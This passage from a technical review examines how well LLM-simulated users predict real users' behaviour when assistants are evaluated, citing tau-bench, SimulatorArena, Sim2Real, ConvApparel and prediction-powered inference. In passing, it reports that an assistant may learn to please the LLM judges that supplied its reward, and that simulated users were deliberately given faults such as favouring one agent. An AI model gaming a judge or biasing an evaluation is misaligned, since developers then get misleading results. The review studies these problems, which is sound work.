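Yao and colleagues also measured reliability as the chance that an assistant passes the same task on all k attempts. GPT-4o passed 61% of retail tasks on average, but its chance of passing the same task on all eight attempts was below 25%. The assistant ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so most of the variation between attempts probably came from the customer. A simulated customer with more varied behaviour could make the same assistant look less reliable.

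### Ratings of tutors and writing assistants

SimulatorArena doesn't use tau-bench. Its researchers paid crowd workers to hold 909 conversations with nine assistants, 450 of them about maths problems and 459 about writing a letter, blog post or story. The workers rated each conversation from 1 to 10. Simulated users then worked on the same tasks with the same assistants, and GPT-4o rated those conversations. (The maths results leave out 23 conversations that ended after one turn.)

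The table shows the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings for single conversations, for 27 group averages, and for the nine assistants' overall averages. A correlation of 1 means that both sets put everything in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The 27 groups are presumably the nine assistants at three difficulty levels, or with three types of document.

| Simulated user | Maths, single | Maths, 27 groups | Maths, 9 assistants | Writing, single | Writing, 27 groups | Writing, 9 assistants |
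|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Reasons first | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Reasons first, length limit | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Reasons first, best profile | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

The headline correlation of about 0.7 is for the 27 groups. Each group contains about 16 conversations, so much of the difference between individual users averages out. For single conversations the correlation is at most 0.36, which makes the simulation a poor guide to how one person will rate one conversation. The group correlation may also partly reflect differences in task difficulty, which don't show which assistant is better.

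The columns with nine assistants matter most for choosing an assistant. In maths, even the plain prompt ranked them in nearly the same order as people did. In writing, no prompt in the table got a rank correlation above 0.37, but much of that is because people rated seven of the nine assistants almost equally. Those seven had average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, from 51 conversations each, so their true order is uncertain. The other two were clearly worse, at 7.45 and 5.92. An ordinary correlation, which takes the size of the gaps into account, is 0.93 with the best profile. The simulation could therefore identify the weak writing assistants but couldn't reliably order the good ones.

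The first two rows nearly isolate the effect of the reasoning stage. Reasoning before each message brought the group ratings closer to people's, particularly in writing, but it didn't improve the match on the results of the conversations. Agreement on whether the user reached the right answer in maths fell slightly, from 0.65 to 0.61 (macro F1, where 1 is perfect), and the correlation for the quality of the finished document fell from 0.73 to 0.70. Simulated messages in the writing task also grew from 78 words to 124, compared with 33 for people. The comparison has no reported significance test and covers only 27 groups, so it is weak evidence that reasoning brings the ratings closer to people's.

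Adding a user profile produced a statistically significant improvement on both tasks. The best profile for maths described how the person interacts, such as how often they ask for clarification. The best one for writing also covered their background, preferences and writing style. But the researchers extracted these details largely from the conversations they wanted to reproduce, and chose the best of several profiles for each task after seeing the results. A team testing an assistant for new users would not have those conversations or results to work from. For the writing ratings, limiting the length of messages worked as well as a full profile.

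### How the Sim2Real index works

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues had three separate groups of people each work through all 165 tau-bench tasks, for 495 conversations. GPT-5.2 was the assistant for both these people and the 31 models that simulated users.

Their index runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of six parts. Four describe behaviour: communication style, how the customer gives information, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. Each of these is an average over several measures, such as the share of messages with a polite phrase. If the simulated figure is M and the human one is H, the measure's score is

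100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives a score of 48. The fifth part compares survey ratings. The sixth compares how often the assistant succeeds with simulated and real users. It sorts tasks into five difficulty levels, averages the gap between simulated and real success rates across them, and subtracts that average from 100.

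DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best index.

| Part of the index | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Giving information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Asking for clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reacting to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Survey ratings | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Assistant's success | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Average | 76.0 | 92.7 |

Communication style accounts for 7 points of the 16.7-point gap between DeepSeek and people, while the assistant's success accounts for less than one. A simulator with a low index can therefore still give a fairly accurate success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.3 overall, but its error on success was 8.1 points, the same as the error between groups of people.

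Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, show that making a simulated customer sound more human can also make a benchmark less accurate. They reused 483 of the human conversations and compared several ways of prompting the simulated customer. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the user model, one set of personas made the customer much harder for an LLM judge to tell from a person, but raised the error in the assistant's overall success rate from 9 points to 22.

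In the Sim2Real study, the assistant succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose user models than with people. Its success rate was 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the higher rates to an "easy mode" in which simulated customers give complete information at the start and cooperate when the assistant makes mistakes. The assistant did worse with the four models trained specially to imitate people or users than it did with people.

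Some of the gap could also arise because the participants were playing a role. Someone reading a stranger's travel plans from a side panel may forget a detail that a real traveller would remember. The 63.6% might therefore underestimate the assistant's success with real customers.

GPT-5.1 also rated the assistant higher than people did, by 55% of the scale's length for human-likeness and by 18% for overall score. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

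People's opinions also differed from the database check. They considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Both measures are incomplete, because customers can't see when a refund goes to the wrong card and the check doesn't measure whether they left annoyed. A simulation that reproduces the pass rate exactly could therefore still mispredict which assistant customers would prefer.

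### Success rates for different groups

Seshadri and colleagues first measured how much the result depends on the user model. With GPT-4o always as the assistant, success on the 115 retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two developers testing the same assistant with different user models could therefore report results about nine points apart. In PARE, changing the user model also changed which assistant succeeded most often.

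They then recruited people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for most groups. Each person did four of 18 retail tasks with the same assistant. In the US, they compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The simulated customer's success rate on these tasks averaged 50%. The last column is the average gap between real and simulated success across six difficulty levels.

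| Participants | Success with people | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated average of 50% nearly matches the success rate of Standard American English speakers but is about 11 points too high for AAVE speakers. The difference between the two groups remained significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, where the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. Race and dialect always went together in the study, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from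 language. Success did not differ significantly between countries.

A benchmark with one default customer produces one success rate for everybody, so it would miss the gap between these groups. Describing the customer's background doesn't reliably fix this. When Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated customer a typical name and a city, the average error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria.

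The errors at each difficulty level are less certain than they look. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by how often the assistant passed in five attempts with a simulated customer, then used the same five attempts to calculate the simulated success rate. On tasks that the assistant never passed in simulation, it succeeded with US participants 30.8% of the time. But a task that the assistant passes 30% of the time has a 17% chance of producing five failures in a row, and would then count as a 0% task. A second set of simulated conversations on these 0% tasks would probably have given a success rate above 0%. Comparing the two sets would show how much of the average error is due to chance. This problem doesn't affect the difference in success between the two US groups.

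Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations from each group. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and the assistant alone for 24%. With simulated customers, the figures were 40% and 49%. Yao and colleagues, in their own analysis of 40 failures with simulated customers, found the assistant at fault in 36. A developer who reads only simulated failures would work on the assistant's mistakes with the database and could overlook how often real people misunderstand the assistant or leave out part of a request.

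### When inflated scores keep their order

Here are five invented assistants whose success rates are all inflated in simulation.

| Assistant | Success with people | Success in simulation | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 82% | 12 points |
| B | 62% | 76% | 14 points |
| C | 54% | 69% | 15 points |
| D | 45% | 58% | 13 points |
| E | 34% | 50% | 16 points |

Every simulated score is at least 12 points too high, but the ranking of the assistants is correct. A team using these scores to find the best assistant would correctly choose A, but a team launching any assistant with a success rate above 75% would launch both A and B, even though neither exceeds that rate with real users.

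Suppose the developers of assistant A make a new version that asks fewer questions before acting. Real customers often leave out details, so the success rate with them drops from 70% to 67%. Simulated customers give all the details in their first message, so skipping the questions does no harm. The success rate with them rises from 82% to 84%, which wrongly suggests that the new version is better.

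The order changed because the simulation inflated the worse assistant's score by 17 points and the better one's by 12, and this 5-point difference exceeded the real gap of 3. In general, two assistants keep their order if the real gap between them is larger than any extra inflation the worse one receives. The rank correlation across all six assistants is still 0.94, even though the simulation reversed the only comparison the developers wanted to make.

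A small study with human users wouldn't settle that question either. Each version would need about 1,900 conversations for a gap of 3 percentage points between success rates near 70% to reach twice its standard error.

### Why a correlation of 0.7 and "unreliable" can both be right

The studies measured different things. SimulatorArena compared average ratings of tutoring and writing help, which an overly polite simulated user might shift slightly. In tau-bench, one wrong item in an order is enough to fail the task.

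The studies also used different standards of comparison. SimulatorArena's 0.7 clearly improves on the 0.55 and 0.26 from simpler prompts, at less than 3% of the cost of human evaluation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues judged simulated customers against the level of agreement between groups of people, which is a much harder standard to meet. Seshadri and colleagues judged them against each group's actual success rate.

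Most importantly, the 0.7 measures ranking match, while the two tau-bench studies mostly tested level match. Neither study can show whether simulated customers rank assistants correctly, because the people in each study used a single assistant. Kantharuban and Mueller likewise say that only human studies with several agents can show whether more accurate success rates preserve the ranking.

The case for simulation is that most development decisions compare assistants, and errors shared by all the assistants cancel out. SimulatorArena's maths results show that quite unrealistic simulated users can still rank assistants in roughly the right order. The plain prompt produced messages more than five times as long as people's but gave a correlation of 0.90. Human evaluation is noisy too, as the three groups of people in the Sim2Real study differed from each other by about 8 points on the assistant's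 success.

The argument against trusting simulated rankings is that simulation errors often differ between assistants. In the sales and pushback studies, the size of the error depended on what the assistant had just done, so it may change when a new version behaves differently. Developers also mostly choose between assistants that perform similarly, which is where SimulatorArena's writing results are weakest. If they test many changes and keep those with the highest simulated scores, they will tend to select changes that the simulation overrates. Even from a correct ranking, they can't tell whether the best assistant is good enough to launch, or whether it fails one group of customers much more often than another.

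Both arguments seem sound, and they support using simulation to discard clearly worse assistants and tests with people to choose among the rest. Zhou, Sun and colleagues similarly recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then checking whether the ranking holds with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

A newer study, *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), tests whether simulated users' reactions rank agents in the same order as real users' reactions. It used 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents to make things such as web apps and games. Of six simulated users, SimulatorArena's came closest to the real ranking, although another behaved more like the real users. The same language model labelled the real and simulated reactions, so its mistakes could have made the two rankings look more alike.

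Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also planted ten faults in a simulated user, such as approving broken work or changing its goal, to test whether existing measures of realism would detect them. SimulatorArena's measures detected six and the Sim2Real index detected none. The comparison favours SimulatorArena somewhat, because a fault counted as detected if any one of its several measures fell, whereas Sim2Real had only a single index. Neither detected the fault of instructing the simulated user to favour one agent, even though this changed the agents' ranking.

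## Making simulated users more accurate and correcting their errors

Most of the simulated users described so far are prompted general-purpose models, and better prompts, such as those that limit what the user knows, have only partly fixed their errors. Researchers can also train the user model on records of what people did, test how it reacts to an unfamiliar assistant, and use a few human choices to correct the simulated ones.

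### Training on what people did

The simplest kind of training is imitation through supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model to make a real user's next message more probable, given what came before it. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites two small models trained on about 2.9 million answers from social science experiments. Their errors on new experiments were 30% and 26% smaller than GPT-4o's.

Training a model to imitate a person's replies rewards it for matching their wording as much as their meaning. Someone who dislikes a policy might say so plainly one day and sarcastically the next. A model trained on their comments may learn their favourite emojis and still express the opposite opinion. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *HUMANLM* that this was common.

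HumanLM trains a model to work out the user's state of mind before it writes the reply. The state has six parts: beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotion and communication style. During training, the model writes several guesses about one part, such as the user's stance, and an LLM judge scores how well each guess fits the user's real reply. Reinforcement learning then makes the better guesses more likely. The model also writes complete replies, which the judge scores. Scoring only the whole reply would be less useful, because a reply with the right stance and the wrong emotion could get the same score as one with the wrong stance and the right emotion.

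Across six datasets, including book reviews, emails and chats with AI assistants, HumanLM beat the best alternative by 16.3% on average. The scores were low, averaging 13.2 out of 100 for HumanLM and 10.4 for the next-best method. On chats with AI assistants, the gain was only 4.3%, from 5.83 to 6.08.

Wu and colleagues also asked 111 people to reply to a Reddit post and then compare their reply with three simulated ones. HumanLM's was the most similar 41.4% of the time, against 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two models.

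These experiments also show how the reasoning stage affects scores. Having the untrained model reason before replying lowered its average score from 9.5 to 8.4. Adding invented thoughts to imitation training raised the score from 6.5 to 8.6, still below the untrained model's 9.5. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the score was 10.3 without reasoning and 10.4 with it. HumanLM reached 13.2 with training that also scored the user's state, but the judge inferred that state from the reply, and nobody asked the users what they had been thinking.

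### Learning thoughts and actions together

*Beyond Action Imitation* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents an advertising simulator built at Tencent, a Chinese internet company. The simulator reads a user's history, writes a thinking trace about an advert, and predicts one of four actions: skip, click, convert (for example, by buying the product) or give negative feedback.

The logs contain users' actions but not their reasoning, so Chen and colleagues had a larger model write reasoning traces. When it predicted the wrong action, they told it what the user had done and had it write a trace leading to that action. They trained a smaller model on the better traces, then used reinforcement learning to reward both correct actions and traces that an LLM judge considered factual and logical.

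Training raised the smaller model's weighted F1, a score for predicting the four actions, from 55.2 to 62.2 out of 100. The larger model reached 60.2 without training. Rewarding only the smaller model's actions gave 60.6, so rewarding its thinking as well added about 1.6 points. Without the training on traces, it added only 0.1. With 1,000 test cases, neither difference is strong evidence that better thoughts lead to better predictions.

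Adding the user's past reactions to adverts mattered much more, raising the larger model's score from 37.8 with no history to 58.9. This fits the finding that developers' own histories help predict which code they accept. A team with such records should probably put them in the context stage before paying for training.

The traces may help a developer think of reasons an advert failed, but they aren't evidence of the real reasons. Human annotators broadly agreed with the LLM judge about the quality of 100 traces, but neither the annotators nor the judge could know what the users had thought.

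### Whether a better simulator trains a better assistant

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, judged simulated users by the assistants they help to train. They trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One was a model prompted to role-play, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat. LLM judges scored the conversations, and those scores were the training reward.

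In a test reported in May 2026, 283 people each worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side, picking the better reply for at least five turns. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no detectable improvement. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing user 57.3% of the time.

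Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulated users it hadn't trained with. The table shows the judges' average scores out of 100. The last row gives scores with a simulated user fine-tuned on later conversations with different assistants.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-play | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
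| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look equally good when tested with the role-playing user, but they differ by about ten points when tested with the fine-tuned users. Suh and colleagues attribute the gap to the role-playing model's cooperative, predictable behaviour, which exposes the assistant to only a narrow range of conversations during training. Real users leave things out and rephrase requests confusingly, and an assistant handles such messages badly if its training rarely included them.

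The table shows that results from fine-tuned simulated users can be misleading too. With these users, the assistant trained on role-play scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, but people saw no improvement. The judges that gave these scores had also supplied the training reward, so the assistant may partly have learned to produce responses that those judges score highly.

People tested only the simplest role-playing user. On an automated benchmark, the assistant trained with that user beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Starting from real opening messages raised this to 59.9%, and adding random personas to the role-playing prompt raised it to 61.3%, so people might have noticed an improvement if they had tested a better prompt. The rate with the fine-tuned user was 68.4%. A larger model raised the fine-tuned user's rate to 75.0% but brought no significant gain for the role-playing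 user. On maths and coding tasks, the simplest role-playing user and the fine-tuned one produced assistants that did equally well, within the margin of error, so these results may not apply to code suggestions.

AlpacaFarm's noisy annotators were more realistic than a single prompt but trained a worse model, which seems to contradict this result. However, those annotators supplied the reward, while Suh and colleagues' simulated users supplied only the messages. Part of the annotators' realism also came from random reversals, which carry no information about what people want. Realistic variety may therefore help in users' messages but do harm when it affects the reward.

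### Testing reactions as well as resemblance

A simulator trained on human data can be too narrow in the same way. Suppose programmers reject nearly every suggestion longer than ten lines, but the assistant in the training log rarely made suggestions that long. The simulator could match the log's acceptance rate exactly without having learned to reject long suggestions. It would then accept far too many suggestions from a new assistant that writes whole functions.

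To test for this, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, built a good shopping assistant and a deliberately bad one. The bad one misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and searched with incomplete product information. The software randomly assigned shopping tasks to the two assistants, which produced 4,146 conversations with 897 people. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and rated how they had felt at each turn. With the bad assistant, average satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23 and frustration rose from 0.06 to 0.16.

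Meshi and colleagues then gave two simulated users data from the good assistant only and had them talk to the bad one. One was a fine-tuned model, and the other received three similar real conversations as examples at every turn. Both became more frustrated, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did. A third had only a prompt, which allowed it to quit if it got too annoyed. In *ConvApparel*, a separate summary of the work, Meshi and Goldman (2026) report that it remained unnaturally polite and patient.

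None of the three sounded human. A classifier trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones gave the simulated ones an average probability of 0.004 of being real. Even a simple classifier using only single words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. So a simulated user can be easy to identify and still react to a bad assistant in roughly the right way, which is more useful for comparing assistants than a convincing style.

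The reactions are harder to measure than the style, though. An LLM judge rated the simulated users' frustration, but on real conversations its ratings exaggerated the difference between the assistants and correlated only weakly with the users' own reports (Kendall's tau of about 0.17). Other people reading the same conversations did no better. The acceptance rate needs less interpretation, but its 10.8% fall among real users wasn't statistically significant, so the data can't establish how much it should fall among simulated users.

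Three real examples helped here, although earlier they didn't teach GPT-6 Luna to react to an assistant's agreement or disagreement. Perhaps a plainly useless shopping assistant is easier to react to. Most new versions of an assistant differ from the old one much less than ConvApparel's two assistants differ from each other.

A good test should also include a change that people didn't react to, because a simulator that shows an effect almost everywhere will pass any test made up only of real effects. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a replication of 156 psychology and management studies. Depending on the model, simulated participants reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also showed significant effects in up to 83% of cases where the human result wasn't significant.

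### When the simulated person changes too

Changing the assistant can also change the person the user model is playing, so even a plausible reaction may come from a different person than intended. Lin and colleagues tested for this drift by having simulated users discuss a book or film with an assistant instructed to be positive or negative about it. In separate copies of the conversation, they asked how likely the user was to read or watch it, and about facts such as the user's race, the user's politics and whether the user had already heard of the title.

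For many models, the answers to the factual questions differed between the two assistants. Two of the smallest models hardly drifted on films. Lin and colleagues suggest that weaker models infer less about a person from the conversation, so a more capable user model may need more careful checking.

As details were added to the personas a few at a time, the estimated effect of the assistant changed over the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had biased the first estimates. No real people took part, so the experiments can't show that the final estimates were closer to human reactions.

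Comparing the answers to factual questions needs no human data, so a team can do it for every new assistant. The comparison can reveal a problem but can't rule one out, because a simulated programmer could have the same background under both assistants and still react wrongly to one of them.

### Correcting simulated choices with human ones

A simulator that is usually right can still give a wrong answer about a group. Hullman and colleagues describe a case in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but the errors weren't random, so they didn't average out. Confidence intervals calculated from those labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time, instead of 95%.

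Prediction-powered inference deals with this by using people to measure the simulator's error. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give a version with an adjustable weight, w. For an average such as an acceptance rate, the estimate is

human mean + w × (simulated mean on all cases − simulated mean on the cases people also judged)

Suppose programmers judge 200 randomly chosen suggestions from an assistant and accept 12%. A simulated user accepts 58% of the same 200 and 60% of 10,000 suggestions from the same assistant. With w = 1, the estimate is 12% + (60% − 58%) = 14%.

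The simulator accepts far too many suggestions, but this error affects both simulated means, so it cancels. The remaining difference adjusts for the chance that the 200 suggestions were slightly less appealing than the rest.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Human choices alone | 12% | 2.3 |
| w = 1, simulator unrelated to people's choices | 14% | 4.2 |
| w = 1, best possible simulator at these rates | 14% | 3.6 |
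| w = 0.2, best possible simulator at these rates | 12.4% | 2.2 |

With w = 1, the result is less precise than ignoring the simulator. The simulated rate on 200 suggestions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the 2-point adjustment could easily be noise. A smaller weight adds less noise. Let Y be 1 if the person accepts and 0 otherwise, let f be the same for the simulator, and let n and N be the numbers of human and simulated cases. The best weight is then

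w = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f))

For the best possible simulator, the best weight is 0.0504 / (1.02 × 0.2436), or about 0.2. If the simulator's choices are unrelated to people's, the best weight is 0 and the estimate is the human mean. In large samples, the best weight never makes the estimate less precise than using human data alone.

Even the best possible simulator barely helps here, because its acceptance rate is so different from people's. Of the 200 suggestions, people accepted 24 and the simulator 116. At best, the simulator accepted all 24 of theirs, plus 92 that they rejected. Its "accept" therefore means only a 21% chance that a person accepted. If p is the human acceptance rate and q is the simulator's higher one, the correlation between their choices can be at most

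√[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))]

which is 0.31 for rates of 12% and 58%. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the saving in human data is roughly the square of the correlation, or 10% here. The 10,000 simulated choices are worth about 21 extra human ones.

This limit applies to yes-or-no choices. A researcher can get around it by using the user model's probability of accepting, taken from token probabilities or repeated runs. If a simulator gave a 90% probability to every suggestion people accept and 50% to every one they reject, its average would be about 55%, which is far too high. But it would separate the two groups perfectly, and the corrected estimate would be about as precise as one from 10,000 human choices. For this purpose, a simulator's average matters less than whether it gives higher probabilities to the suggestions people are more likely to accept.

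Adding simulated data to human data has produced modest gains in practice. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones about moral dilemmas was equivalent to adding at most 1,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. In two large social surveys, the gain was at most 14%. They ask whether a researcher with enough human data to measure the simulator's error might do just as well with the human data alone. This will often be true when the goal is to estimate a single acceptance rate.

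The method's conditions are also easy to break when testing assistants. The cases judged by people must be a random sample of all the cases, or the researcher must reweight them to match. Human choices about an old assistant therefore can't correct simulated choices about a new one, and comparing two assistants requires human choices for both. The simulator must not have been trained on the human choices used for the correction, because it would look more accurate on those cases than on the rest.

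The usual formulas also assume that the human choices are independent, but 200 choices from ten programmers are not. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions also assume researchers don't use earlier answers to decide what to show people next.

*Beyond the Mean* cites a direct comparison on surveys in which prompting, fine-tuning and correction complemented each other. Fine-tuning can bring a simulator's choices closer to people's, which makes the correction more precise, and the correction removes average error that remains. A team that has recorded few human choices has to divide them between fine-tuning and correction.

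### A checklist for reporting a staged simulation

- The user model's exact version and temperature, the full prompt for each stage, and which earlier text each stage can see.
- The options and their order, the number of runs per case, and how the researchers counted unreadable or postponed answers.
- Any human data used for training or examples, and which assistant those people were using.
- Results with at least one other user model, and with the reasoning stage removed.
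- Which kind of match the researchers tested (level, ranking, effect or individual), and on how many people.
- Real and simulated acceptance rates for at least two assistants that differ in the way under study.
- The simulated users' answers to background questions under each assistant.
- For a corrected estimate, how the researchers chose the human cases, the weight, and the human-only estimate with its standard error.
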